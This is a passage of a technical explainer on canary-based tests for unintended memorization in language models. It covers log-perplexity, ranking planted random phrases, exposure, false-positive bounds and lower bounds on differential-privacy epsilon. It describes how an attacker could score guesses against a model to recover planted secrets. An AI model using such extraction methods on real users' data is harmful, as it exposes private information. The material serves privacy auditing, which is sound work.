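# Rank-based tests for unintended memorization in language models: random sampling, the comparison set and the meaning of the rank

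## What the random-sampling test is and how it is run

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. That text often contains private material such as emails, chat messages or search queries, and the trained model can retain pieces of it. The random-sampling test measures this retention. A tester plants a random phrase in the training data, trains the model, and then compares the probability the model gives that phrase with the probabilities it gives many other random phrases of the same length. The result is the planted phrase's rank, where 1 means that the model gave it a higher probability than any of the others.

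*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of ranking planted phrases. Two papers from Google then gave the test its name and usual form. *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning* (Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2020) applied it to models trained in simulation, and *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a model for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard app. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, uses much the same method to rank planted four-digit codes in models of up to 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1.3 million in the Google teams' keyboard models.

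### How a language model scores a sequence

A language model treats text as a series of tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Given the start of a text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Carlini and colleagues give the example of "Mary had a little". A model trained on English should give "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one, even though "the" is a common word, because the phrase needs a noun next.

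The probability of a whole sequence is the probability of the first word, times that of the second word given the first, and so on to the end. If a model gives the three words of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16 in turn, the phrase has probability 1/128. These products quickly become very small as sequences get longer, so testers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and reverse the sign to make the result positive. With base-2 logarithms, the values for the three words are 1, 2 and 4 bits, which add up to 7 bits for the phrase.

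This sum is the log-perplexity. For a sequence of words s₁, s₂, …, sₙ that follows some opening text p, the definition is:

log-perplexity(s | p) = −log₂ Pr(s₁ | p) − log₂ Pr(s₂ | p, s₁) − … − log₂ Pr(sₙ | p, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". A lower log-perplexity means a likelier sequence.

Log-perplexity is a sum over the words in a sequence, and no word can reduce it. Longer phrases therefore tend to score worse, so a fair comparison needs sequences of equal length. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking, because changing it multiplies every score by the same constant. Carlini and colleagues use base 2, which gives bits, while the two Google papers don't specify a base. Thakkar and colleagues also report "perplexity" in another sense used in the literature, the exponential of a model's average loss on test text, which measures the model's general quality and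 isn't used in the ranking.

### Why the score alone cannot show memorization

A low log-perplexity does not by itself show that a model has memorized a phrase. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with "Mary had a little lamb" and "correct horse battery staple". Any decent model of English gives the nursery rhyme a lower log-perplexity, even if the rhyme never appeared in its training data and the four unrelated words did. The rhyme has a low log-perplexity because it is natural English, and the measure does not separate that cause from exposure during training.

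There is also no fixed perplexity threshold for memorization. In *SoK*, a survey of memorization research, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) point out that perplexity depends heavily on the model's architecture, the make-up of the dataset and the application. For a five-word phrase and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a model that had learned nothing and treated all words as equally likely would give a log-perplexity of about 66 bits, or 13.3 bits per word. If a trained model gives 40 bits instead, the lower value could equally be because the phrase was in the training data or because it contains a few very common words.

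A cleaner approach would be to train the model twice, once with the phrase and once without it, and compare the scores. Usynin and colleagues use this comparison to formally define memorization as the effect of an item's presence in the training data on the model's expected performance on that item. Estimating this effect directly requires a great many training runs, because the expectation is over the randomness of training.

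The random-sampling test needs only one model. Instead of using a second model trained without the phrase, it compares the phrase with others that the first model was not trained on. This works only if the other phrases are fair substitutes. For a natural phrase, it is hard to say what a fair substitute would be, because nobody can list the lines that might just as well have been written in place of "Mary had a little lamb". If the tester drew the phrase at random, the list is known exactly, because it consists of every other phrase the draw could have produced.

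### Unintended memorization and the canary

A model must retain some information from its training text to learn. Unintended memorization is the retention of text that is irrelevant to the model's task, such as one person's secret. For example, a keyboard model is more useful if it has learned that digits follow "my social security number is", but not if it has also retained the digits a particular user typed there.

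Unintended memorization differs from overfitting, in which a model performs well on its training data and worse on new text. Carlini's plain-language account of the research, *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks* (2019), describes overfitting as a global property of the model across its whole dataset and unintended memorization as local to a particular item, such as a single credit card number. Carlini counts an item as memorized if the model gives it a significantly higher likelihood than expected by chance. The rank quantifies this comparison with chance.

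Testers do not usually know which secrets their data contains, so they make one up. A canary is a randomly generated phrase planted in the training data so that its memorization can be measured. *The Secret Sharer* builds each canary from a format, which is fixed text with holes in it, and fills the holes at random. For example, the format might be "The random number is" followed by nine blank digits. The set of all possible fillings is called the randomness space. In this example it has a billion members, each of which had the same chance of becoming the canary.

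Because the filling is drawn at random, the rest of the training data holds no information about it and can improve the canary's score only by accident. The tester also knows every filling that could have been drawn. A canary of random words is very unlikely to resemble ordinary language, so it should not overlap with what the model ought to learn. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) uses "canaries" differently, for the genuine training examples that are most vulnerable to detection.

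This literature also uses three other terms. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record or one user changes the distribution of trained models only slightly. A number called epsilon sets the strength of the guarantee. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Federated learning trains a model on users' own devices. Each device computes an update from its local text, and a central server averages the updates without receiving the text.

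### The procedure

Thakkar et al. and Ramaswamy et al. define the test almost identically. Both worked with small word-level models meant for phones, with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words. The steps are as follows.

1. **Draw the canary.** The tester picks five words from the vocabulary, each independently and with equal probability. Thakkar and colleagues obtained phrases such as "qualifier winded alike configs txt" and "dns scoring investigate compact auto". The keyboard model of Ramaswamy and colleagues was for Spanish, and one of their canaries reads "domicilio mariposa haberlo cercanas partido".

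2. **Plant it.** The tester inserts copies of the phrase into the training data. The number of copies is the dose, and a tester normally plants several canaries at different doses to see how memorization grows with repetition.

3. **Train the model.** Carlini and colleagues insist that this run should match the real one in every respect, with the same architecture, optimizer, number of steps and settings, because each of these can change how much the model memorizes.

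4. **Split the canary.** The opening words become the prefix and the remaining words the suffix. Thakkar and colleagues use a prefix of one word, which leaves a suffix of four. Ramaswamy and colleagues use two words and three.

5. **Sample the comparison set.** The tester draws a large number of random suffixes of the same length as the canary's, again choosing each word uniformly from the vocabulary. Both teams draw two million.

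6. **Score everything.** The tester gives the model the canary's prefix and computes the log-perplexity of the canary's suffix, then does the same for each sampled suffix after that same prefix.

7. **Count.** The canary's rank is its position when all the suffixes stand in order of log-perplexity, with the likeliest at 1.

Carlini and colleagues used canaries of five or seven words for Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that completes sentences. Both later teams chose five words because their smaller models encode long contexts less efficiently.

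All five words in these canaries are random, so they have no fixed text such as "random number is". During scoring, the prefix serves as the fixed text. Every candidate suffix follows the same prefix, and the probability of the prefix is not part of the score. The test therefore measures how strongly the model associates a canary's suffix with its prefix, compared with other suffixes that could have followed it.

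Even if the canary was never in the training data, the model will assign different likelihoods to the uniformly sampled alternatives. A suffix of everyday words will score better than one containing "configs" or "saml". The canary's score is subject to the same variation because it came from the same draw. By luck, it may consist of common words and rank fairly high even if the model never trained on it. The false positive rate follows from elementary probability.

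The test samples suffixes because there are too many to score them all. With 10,000 words to choose from at each position, there are 10¹² possible three-word suffixes and 10¹⁶ possible four-word ones. Carlini estimates that scoring every nine-digit number would take a few hours on a graphics processor, and that scoring every sixteen-digit number, of which there are also 10¹⁶, would take thousands of years of processor time. The test uses two million sampled suffixes to represent the whole space, and the sample size limits how precisely it can rank a well-memorized canary.

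When the randomness space is small, a tester can skip sampling. Schwarzschild and colleagues used four-digit secrets, with commas between the digits so that each digit forms its own token, and scored all 10,000 possible codes. Their comparison set is the entire randomness space, so the rank is exact.

The tester needs to know the full canary and the probabilities the model outputs, but does not need access to the model's internal parameters. Ramaswamy and colleagues liken the test to an attacker who already has a guess at the phrase and wants to know whether it is right. The attacker can score the guess and a batch of random phrases, then see whether the guess stands out. They describe their measurements as a deliberate overestimate of what a realistic attacker could learn, but concede that a cleverer technique, such as inspecting the parameters directly, might reveal more.

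### The rank formula and its off-by-one problem

Write p for the prefix, s for the canary's suffix and R for the comparison set. Both Google papers define the rank as a count:

rank = the number of sequences r in R for which log-perplexity(r | p) ≤ log-perplexity(s | p)

The canary's rank is the number of sequences that are at least as likely as the canary under the model. This definition comes from Carlini and colleagues, who apply it to the whole randomness space. That space contains the canary, so the count always includes it and the lowest possible rank is 1.

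A random sample of two million suffixes out of 10¹², however, has about two chances in a million of including the canary's own. Taken literally, the formula would therefore give a perfectly memorized canary a count of 0, and a count of 1 would mean that one alternative had equalled or beaten it. Neither Google paper mentions this. Both treat rank 1 as the best result, and Thakkar and colleagues make it their criterion for calling a canary memorized, so the natural reading is that the canary counts as a member of the set.

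Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, states the convention explicitly. The tester withholds n reference sequences from training, counts those with a smaller loss than the canary (loss is used here in place of log-perplexity), and adds 1. The rank therefore runs from 1, when no reference has a smaller loss, to n + 1, when all of them do. This is equivalent to adding the canary to the set and ranking it among the n + 1 sequences. Jagielski counts only references with a strictly smaller loss, whereas the older formula also counts ties against the canary. Exact ties should be rare because each loss is a sum of several finely graded numbers.

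With millions of references, it hardly matters whether the canary is counted in the set. Increasing the set's size from 2,000,000 to 2,000,001 changes exposure, the measure derived from it, by less than a millionth of a point. The choice matters more in a small set. A canary that ranks ahead of nine references is first of ten, so a tester who divided by nine would get one ninth instead of one tenth and understate how far the canary stands out.

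### Exposure: the rank as a saving in guesses

A rank is hard to interpret without the size of the set, because tenth place is remarkable among a billion but not among twenty. Exposure combines the rank and the set size, and Carlini and colleagues derive it from a guessing game.

Let N be the size of the randomness space. Somebody wants to find the canary and knows its format, but has no access to the model. All fillings are equally likely, so the guesser can only try them in some arbitrary order and will need about N/2 attempts on average. Now let the guesser query the model. A better strategy becomes available, which is to score all N candidates and try them from the likeliest downwards. The canary then turns up at exactly the attempt given by its rank. The ratio of the two numbers of guesses expresses what access to the model is worth:

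guesses without the model ÷ guesses with the model = (N/2) ÷ rank

Only the scale of this ratio is of interest, so Carlini and colleagues take its logarithm to base 2, which is log₂ N − log₂ rank − 1. They then drop the constant 1 for convenience:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

Exposure ranges from 0, for a canary ranked last, to log₂ N, for a canary ranked first, where N is the size of the set. Each additional point of exposure halves the ratio of the canary's rank to N.

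Discarding the constant can make the scale misleading, because a canary exactly halfway down the list has an exposure of 1, not 0, even though the ranking saves the guesser no guesses. An exposure of about 1 is therefore the ordinary result for a phrase the model has not memorized. An exposure of 0 would mean that the model rated every other candidate more likely.

The derivation assumes that the guesser tries candidates in order of raw score, and Carlini and colleagues allow that better strategies may exist. This order wastes attempts on sequences that would score well under any model, whatever its training data. Jagielski recommends calibrating the scores where possible to correct for how difficult each sequence is in general, and notes that this can raise exposure significantly. A canary's exposure therefore measures how much one simple strategy reduces the number of guesses needed, and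 a more careful strategy might reduce it further.

There is a second way to write the same quantity. The rank counts the sequences that score at least as well as the canary, and dividing by N turns the count into a proportion. That proportion is also a probability, namely the chance that a sequence drawn at random from the space scores at least as well as the canary does. Since log₂ N − log₂ rank equals −log₂(rank/N), it follows that:

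exposure = −log₂ Pr(a random alternative scores at least as well as the canary)

This version involves no guesser, and a tester can estimate exposure without scoring the entire space. The random-sampling test provides the estimate by drawing a sample of alternatives and finding the fraction that match or beat the canary. Suppose that 999 of the two million sampled suffixes do at least as well as the canary. The canary's rank is then 1,000, its rank share is about 1 in 2,000, and its estimated exposure is just under 11.

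Exposure values from different tests are not directly comparable, because the maximum depends on the size of the comparison set. A top-ranked code among the 10,000 used by Schwarzschild and colleagues has an exposure of 13.29, while a top rank against two million sampled suffixes gives an estimate of 20.9. Carlini and colleagues defend this property by arguing that revealing one secret out of a vast number of possibilities does more harm than revealing one out of a few dozen, which anybody could list and try. Still, a reported exposure is hard to interpret without knowing what the canary was ranked against.

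Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, use the same ranking only to test membership, that is, whether a model was trained on a given text. They imagine a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article it posts online. If a company's model later ranks the true identifier near 1 among all the possible ones, the publisher has evidence that the company trained on the article. The publisher already knows the identifier, so this use doesn't involve a guesser trying to learn a secret.

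### A nine-digit example

Carlini and colleagues illustrate the method with an experiment small enough to check in full. They started with the Penn Treebank, a standard research dataset; their version held 5 megabytes of financial news text. They added one canary, "The random number is 281265017", and trained a character-level model with about 600,000 parameters, too small to store the whole dataset. They then computed the log-perplexity of the canary sentence with each of the one billion possible nine-digit strings.

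The canary ranked first, with a log-perplexity of 14.63 bits. The second-ranked candidate, at 18.56 bits, was the same number with one digit changed. The table shows a selection from the top of the list that Carlini and colleagues published. Its last two columns are derived from the digits and the scores.

| Number | Log-perplexity (bits) | Difference from the canary | Times less likely than the canary |
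|---|---|---|---|
| 281265017 | 14.63 | none | 1 |
| 281265117 | 18.56 | seventh digit changed | 15 |
| 281265011 | 19.01 | last digit changed | 21 |
| 528126501 | 20.88 | all digits moved one place right, with a 5 in front and the final 7 lost | 76 |
| 287265017 | 20.99 | third digit changed | 82 |
| 281265010 | 21.36 | last digit changed | 106 |

In this example, the scores themselves are also evidence of memorization. A model with no information about the digits would assign 3.32 bits to each, or 29.9 bits to all nine, and the canary scored less than half of that. The near misses are further evidence because they are distorted copies of the planted number, and a model that had not been trained on that number would not be expected to rank them at the top.

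The canary has rank 1 in a space of a billion, so its exposure is log₂ 1,000,000,000 − log₂ 1, or about 29.9. The guessing argument gives the same figure. A guesser would need around 500 million attempts without the model and one with it. The base-2 logarithm of 500 million is 28.9, which is 1 less than the exposure because the definition leaves out a constant.

Exposure depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them, so an exposure of 29.9 does not mean that the canary is a billion times more likely than its competitors. It was about 15 times more likely than the runner-up. If the two had been only a hundredth of a bit apart, the canary would still have had rank 1 and an exposure of 29.9.

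The model also fails to produce the number when given only the opening words. After "The random number is", the most likely next character is 0, but the canary starts with 2. A greedy search, which takes the most likely character at every step, therefore gets the first digit wrong and cannot go back to correct it. This is consistent with the canary's rank, because many numbers begin with 0, and together they can make 0 the most likely first digit even though each of them is improbable. The canary's first digit is less likely than 0, but its later digits are likely enough to make up the difference. When Carlini supplied the opening "the random number is 2812", the model completed the remaining five digits, 65017, correctly.

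Schwarzschild and colleagues likewise warn that, in current models, ranking first does not guarantee that greedy decoding will produce the code, so they measure recovery separately from exposure. The two Google teams also paired the ranking with a search. Their beam-search test gives the model only the canary's prefix and the total length of the phrase, then builds continuations word by word, keeping the five most likely at each step. Thakkar and colleagues count a canary as memorized if it is the most likely continuation, while Ramaswamy and colleagues count it if it is among the top five.

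## What probability theory says a rank means

The probability that an unmemorized canary ranks near 1 depends only on how the tester drew the canary, so the tester can calculate it without knowing anything about the model, its training data or the words it assigns high probability.

### The rank of a canary the model has not learned

If a model's training had nothing to do with the canary, and no two of the N phrases in the randomness space have equal scores, the canary's rank is uniform between 1 and N. The model's scores put the phrases in an order that does not depend on which one is the canary, and each rank belongs to exactly one phrase. Because the tester drew the canary uniformly from the N phrases, it has a 1/N chance of holding each rank.

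The false positive rate follows directly. Suppose the tester flags a canary when its rank is at most k. Only k phrases hold such ranks, so the chance that a canary the model has not learned is among them is k/N. Zhang and colleagues state this as their Lemma 1. If the tester draws the canary uniformly from the space, and independently of both the collection of the training data and the training run, then:

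false positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

The proof starts with a fixed model. At most k phrases can have rank k or better, so the chance of drawing one of them is at most k/N. This limit is the same for every model, so the average chance over all the models that training might have produced cannot exceed it either.

The limit is "at most" rather than "exactly" because scores can tie. Under the Google teams' definition of rank, phrases with equal scores all take the last of the places they share, which can only make the test less likely to flag a canary. Under Jagielski's definition, which counts only strictly better scores, they all take the first of those places, and the probability can exceed the limit. If a model gave every phrase the same score, all of them would have rank 1, and the test would flag every canary.

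To keep the false positive rate to 1%, a tester with four-digit codes can flag ranks up to 100 out of 10,000, and a publisher with a nine-digit identifier can flag ranks up to 10 million out of a billion. The rate stays the same however strongly the model favours everyday words or round numbers, because the canary was as likely as any other phrase to contain them.

In a privacy audit, the tester already knows that the canary was in the training data, so the hypothesis is slightly different. It is that training on the canary left no trace in the model, and the canary therefore ranks like a fresh random draw. A rank near 1 is evidence against this hypothesis.

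### What is random when only one model exists

The false positive rate of a membership test is usually defined over training runs, as the probability that the test flags a given phrase when the model was trained without it. A single model is not enough to estimate this probability, and retraining a large model many times costs too much. A tempting shortcut is to run the test on other phrases that were not in the training data and count how many it flags.

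Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show why the shortcut fails. Suppose a model trains without a certain phrase, and randomness in training gives that phrase a loss of 0 in half of all runs and 1 in the other half. Every other untrained phrase always has a loss of 1. A tester who flags losses below 0.5 will wrongly flag the first phrase in half of all runs. The shortcut estimates the false-alarm rate from the other phrases, which are never flagged, so its estimate is zero.

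The rank test avoids this because its probability also accounts for the random draw of the canary. With 1,000 phrases, a cut-off at rank 10 and ties broken at random, the tester has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing the odd phrase, which the test would flag 50.5% of the time. The test would flag any other phrase about 0.95% of the time, slightly less than 1% because the odd phrase sometimes takes one of the top ten places. The average of these two rates, weighted by the chance of each draw, is exactly 1%.

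So the 1% false-alarm rate applies to the whole procedure, including the random draw, and not to each phrase separately. The tester can rely on it with only one model because the randomness comes from the tester's own draw. A tester who had drawn the odd phrase would have a 50% chance of a false alarm and no way of knowing it.

The lemma fixes the false positive rate, which is the proportion of cases without training on the text that the test flags. The probability that a flagged phrase is a false alarm also depends on how common real cases are. Suppose 1,000 publishers each test a model at the 1% level, and the developer trained on the articles of only ten. Even if the test catches all ten, it will also flag about ten of the other 990, so about half the accusations will be wrong.

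Both conditions of the lemma can fail outside a controlled audit. A phrase that somebody wrote for a reason, such as a real password, is not a uniform draw. Independence is easier to overlook, and Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with the Harry Potter books. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn the hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was equally likely, and a developer later removed every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model would still give the books' text a higher probability with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter. Although the draw was uniform, the model would still depend on its outcome through those pages. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest hiding a meaningless random string in a web page's code, where crawlers will collect it but people are unlikely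 to read or repeat it.

### What exposure looks like by chance

Since exposure is minus the base-2 logarithm of the rank share, a uniform rank also determines the distribution of exposure. For a canary the model has not learned, the chance of an exposure of at least e is 2^−e, apart from rounding in small sets. Half of such canaries reach an exposure of 1, a quarter reach 2, one in 32 reaches 5 and one in 1,024 reaches 10.

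The median is therefore 1. The mean is higher, and Jagielski obtains it by averaging the exposure over all possible ranks. Written for a set of N phrases that includes the canary, the sum is:

mean exposure = (1/N) × [(log₂ N − log₂ 1) + (log₂ N − log₂ 2) + … + (log₂ N − log₂ N)]

= log₂ N − (1/N) × log₂(1 × 2 × … × N)

Stirling's approximation puts the natural logarithm of the product 1 × 2 × … × N at about N ln N − N. Dividing by N and converting to base 2 gives log₂ N − 1/ln 2. The two log₂ N terms cancel, which leaves:

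mean exposure ≈ 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44

The mean exceeds the median because a few canaries have large exposures by chance, while none can fall below 0. The approximation is too high for small sets. For a set of ten, the exact mean is 1.14, since exposure can't exceed 3.32. Jagielski prefers to report the median because outliers affect it less.

Testers usually plant several canaries, and the largest exposure among them needs a different baseline than a single canary's. If the model has learned none of 100 independent canaries, the chance that at least one reaches an exposure of 10 is about 9%, and the chance that at least one reaches 7 is slightly more than half. A single canary has a 1-in-1,024 chance of reaching 10, so quoting that probability for a canary picked because it had the largest exposure would overstate the evidence almost a hundredfold.

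These baselines help interpret some of the smaller exposures in *The Secret Sharer*. Carlini and colleagues trained seven models with differentially private methods on text containing one canary and estimated exposures between 1.1 and 3.6. An exposure of 3.6 or more would occur by chance about one time in twelve, so they had good reason to treat the values as negligible. All seven values are above the chance median, which would happen only one time in 128 with seven independent canaries. But if all the models scored the same canary, any chance effect of its digits on its rank would be common to all seven values, so they aren't independent evidence.

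### From exposure to a lower bound on epsilon

In its simplest form, differential privacy with strength epsilon (ε) limits how well any membership test can do. The test's true positive rate, the share of training items it correctly flags, is at most e^ε times its false positive rate. Jagielski uses this limit to draw a conclusion about ε from a set of canary exposures.

The tester plants many canaries and withholds a set of reference phrases drawn in the same way. The loss of the median canary then serves as a threshold, and the test flags every phrase with a smaller loss. Half of the canaries pass, so the true positive rate is 1/2. The false positive rate is the share of references that pass, which is the median canary's rank share, apart from the 1 added in counting the rank. If E is the median exposure, that share is 2 to the power −E. Differential privacy then requires:

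e^ε ≥ (1/2) ÷ 2^(−E) = 2^(E − 1)

and taking natural logarithms gives the bound:

ε ≥ ln 2 × (E − 1)

Suppose the median exposure is 7. Then half the canaries have an exposure of at least 7, but only one reference in 128 does, a ratio of 64. The natural logarithm of 64 is 4.16, so no guarantee with an epsilon below 4.16 can hold for this training procedure. If the median is 1, as expected by chance, the bound is zero because half the references also reach that exposure.

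Jagielski notes that other thresholds also work. If the tester sets the threshold at the most exposed quarter of the canaries, the true positive rate is 1/4 and the bound becomes ln 2 × (E − 2), where E is the exposure at that threshold. Chance alone gives an exposure of 2 at the 75th percentile. In each case the formula subtracts the chance baseline and converts the rest from powers of 2 to powers of e. Stricter thresholds give more information about the canaries at greatest risk, but they require more canaries.

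The worked figure assumes that both rates are known exactly, but the tester can only estimate them from samples. If 10 of 20 canaries pass a threshold fixed in advance, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 27% to 73%. Using the lower end reduces the bound from 4.16 to 3.55, and this does not yet account for error in the false positive rate. Jagielski therefore calls for a statistical correction before the result is reported as a valid bound. The simple corrections also assume that the losses are independent, which is doubtful when one model produced them all. Newer methods avoid this assumption.

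The bound also needs adjusting when a canary is repeated. The standard guarantee covers one record, but a canary planted 16 times is 16 records. Privacy loss can add up over a group, so Jagielski divides the bound by the number of copies, which lowers it from 4.16 to 0.26. If the guarantee covers whole users, the same reasoning means dividing by the number of users who hold the canary, however many copies each has. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) plants repeated canaries to measure how well training protects a secret that a small group shares.

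Median exposure gives only a lower bound on epsilon, so a large value can refute a claimed epsilon, but a small value can't establish that epsilon is small. One of the private models in *The Secret Sharer* had a formal epsilon of a billion, which is no meaningful guarantee, and its canary had an estimated exposure of 2.8. Using that single canary's exposure in place of the median gives a lower bound of about 1.2.

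Measured leakage can also vary widely under the same guarantee. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, ran a strong membership attack on models fine-tuned with an epsilon of 8. They report its success as the probability that a random training item scores higher than a random item from outside the training set, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they trained only a model's last layer, the attack scored 0.98 on a set of chat dialogues and 0.57 on a set of company emails. An auditor who tested only the emails would have had little warning that leakage could be so much higher on other data at the same epsilon.

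### A rank is not a likelihood ratio

Exposure reflects only the order of the scores, so an exposure of 10 means that about one alternative in 1,000 scores at least as well as the canary, however far behind the others are. It doesn't measure how much more likely the canary is than other phrases, though Carlini and colleagues sometimes describe it that way. They say an exposure of 10 in Smart Compose means the model is "1,000× more likely" to generate the canary than another random phrase, and elsewhere that an exposure of 3 means the canary is eight times more likely.

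Two canaries with the same rank and exposure can differ greatly in how much likelier they are than the median alternative. Suppose the log-perplexities of all possible phrases follow a normal distribution. One value in 1,024 lies at least 3.10 standard deviations below the mean, so a canary with an exposure of 10 sits at that point. Each one-bit drop in log-perplexity doubles a phrase's probability. If the standard deviation is 1 bit, the canary is 2 to the power 3.10, or about 9, times likelier than the median alternative. If it is 5 bits, the canary is about 46,000 times likelier.

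The table gives the ratio for several spreads. The last column compares the canary's probability with the average probability of all the alternatives. A few very likely phrases raise this average.

| Standard deviation of log-perplexity (bits) | Canary's probability ÷ median alternative's | Canary's probability ÷ average alternative's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 73 | 28 |
| 3 | 630 | 72 |
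| 4 | 5,400 | 115 |
| 5 | 46,000 | 113 |

The normal curve is a reasonable model for this purpose. In the nine-digit experiment, Carlini and colleagues found that the log-perplexities of the billion possible numbers closely followed a skew-normal curve, which is a bell curve that can lean to one side. A goodness-of-fit test on a million of them showed no significant departure from that curve.

A figure of 1,000 has a precise meaning as a ceiling. At an exposure of 10, the canary can be at most 1,024 times likelier than the average phrase, whatever the shape of the distribution. This is because one phrase in 1,024 is at least as likely as the canary, and those phrases alone bring the average probability over the whole space to at least 1/1,024 of the canary's. The canary reaches the ceiling only if those phrases are exactly as likely as it is and all the others have a probability of practically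 zero. On a bell curve, the ratio to the average never exceeds about 121. The canary's ratio to the median phrase has no ceiling.

The number of guesses saved depends only on the order of the candidates, so none of this affects it. Carlini and colleagues correctly note in the same discussion that an exposure of 8 cuts the expected number of guesses by a factor of over 100; the exact factor is 128, half of 2^8. A tester who wants to know how much more likely the canary is than other candidates has to report the log-perplexities.

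### Has the model learned the phrase or only its words?

Lemma 1 allows a tester to conclude that a canary influenced the model, but not what the model retained. Planting a phrase many times also plants each of its words many times. Training may then make those words more likely in general, or near the canary's prefix, without teaching the model their order. The uniformly drawn alternatives mostly contain other words, which planting does not make more likely in this way, so the canary could outrank them even if the model had not learned it as a sequence.

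A model could give a four-digit code high exposure without having learned the order of its digits. One of the example codes that Schwarzschild and colleagues planted was 2, 8, 9, 3. If a model had learned which four digits belong to this code but nothing about their order, the 24 possible arrangements would fill the top 24 places among the 10,000 codes, and the true code would be equally likely to hold any of them. Its exposure would be at least 8.7 and would average 10.

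With words the gap is larger, because few suffixes in the comparison set share any words with the canary. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words and the canary's suffix has four different words, about 3,200 of two million random suffixes will include at least one of the four, and about two will include more than one.

Suppose the log-perplexities of random suffixes have a standard deviation of 4 bits, and training makes each of the canary's four words four times likelier wherever it could appear. The canary's log-perplexity drops by 8 bits, or two standard deviations. A canary that would have ranked at the median now ranks ahead of all but 2.3% of the alternatives, which is an exposure of 5.5. If each word becomes eight times likelier, the exposure is 9.5. In both cases, the model has learned nothing about the order of the words.

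Whether training has so large an effect on single words is an empirical question. Two hundred copies of a canary add 2% to the count of a word that occurs 10,000 times, but they triple the count of a word that occurs 100 times. Most words in a vocabulary are fairly rare, and a uniform draw is as likely to pick a rare word as a common one, so canaries tend to contain words whose counts rise by a large proportion. But a language model predicts each word from its context, and much of what it learns from a canary may be about the exact sequence rather than the single words.

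Experiments with random word strings provide relevant but inconclusive evidence. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 models on strings of 25 words drawn from the vocabulary of *Moby-Dick*, about 19,000 words, then paired each studied string with a new random string and checked which had the lower loss. After a single pass of training, almost all the models had lower loss on the studied string in the great majority of pairs. However, the words in the new strings were unrelated to those in the studied strings, so a model could have passed this test by remembering individual words rather than whole strings. If the study set held 600 strings, as in Orhan's first experiment, a little over half the words in a new string would have occurred somewhere in training, while all the words in a studied string would have.

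Orhan's later measurements fit the same explanation. When training continued on news articles, a model with 6 billion parameters could no longer complete the random strings after about ten updates, but it still gave them lower losses than it gave new random strings. A model would behave this way if it had kept the words but lost their order, or if it had kept a weak trace of the order.

Orhan also found that after a single pass over random strings, those strings were more likely under the models than ordinary sentences they had not trained on, and the ordinary sentences had become less likely. A tester who ranked a random canary against natural sentences could therefore mistake a general shift towards random text for memory of one phrase. Using random strings as the comparison set guards against that error, but the canary's own words can still affect its rank.

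*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced shuffled passages into training and compared them with the originals. It reports that models were more likely to memorize the originals word for word at all but one of the training checkpoints tested. Order evidently affects how well a model can reproduce a text, but the experiment did not rank a canary against rearrangements of itself.

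The most informative evidence comes from *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026). They generated 200 passages of 100 tokens and planted half of them, each as one exact copy and nine altered copies. They then measured how well the trained model's probabilities separated the planted passages from the rest, and calculated each altered copy's effect as a fraction of an exact copy's.

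For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, reversing the relative order of 10% of the token pairs reduced a copy's value to about 0.53 of an exact copy. Much of the effect therefore depended on order, but scrambled copies still had some effect. When Shilov and colleagues cut the passages into ten-token pieces and scattered them through the training data, the pieces of one copy were together worth 0.31 of an exact copy. When they shuffled the pieces but kept them together, so that half of all token pairs were out of order, the value was 0.44. They conclude that the model retains the shared vocabulary even when little of the order survives.

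This supports the first half of the word-frequency argument, since text that doesn't contain a phrase in its proper order can still raise the phrase's score. It is weaker evidence about short canaries. A ten-token piece keeps its internal order and can be longer than a whole five-word canary, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of single words. The passages were also fluent text from another language model, and each had one intact copy in the training data.

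Marek and colleagues score planted canaries against 256 canaries that they kept out of training. These are the same type of phrase but do not necessarily contain the same words. A stricter test would score the canary's suffix against every rearrangement of its own words after the same prefix. Lemma 1 still applies, because a uniform draw makes every order of a given set of words equally likely. If the model has learned only the words, the true order is no more likely to rank first than any other.

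The drawback is that a short suffix has few rearrangements. Four different words have 24 orders, so the true one will come first by chance once in 24 times, and three different words have only six. A tester would therefore need several canaries. The probability that three independent four-word suffixes would all come first among their rearrangements by chance is 1 in 13,824.

Pooling words across canaries could give a larger comparison set. Ten canaries planted equally often, with 40 different suffix words between them, allow 2,193,360 ordered suffixes of four different words, slightly more than the two million that the Google teams sampled. Every word in these suffixes would have appeared the same number of extra times in training. Ranking a canary within this pool would test whether the model links the canary's words to its prefix, and ranking it among the 24 orderings of its own words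 would test whether the model has learned their order.

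## How the size of the comparison set limits the result

A tester can use a few hundred sampled sequences to tell whether training on a canary affected the model, but even with two million cannot establish that the canary ranks first among all the phrases the tester could have drawn.

### The ceiling on exposure

The highest exposure a test can measure is the base-2 logarithm of the comparison set's size. This maximum is 8 for 256 sequences, about 10 for 1,000 and 20.9 for two million. Doubling the set raises the maximum by one, so a tester would have to score about a billion sequences to measure an exposure of 30 by sampling.

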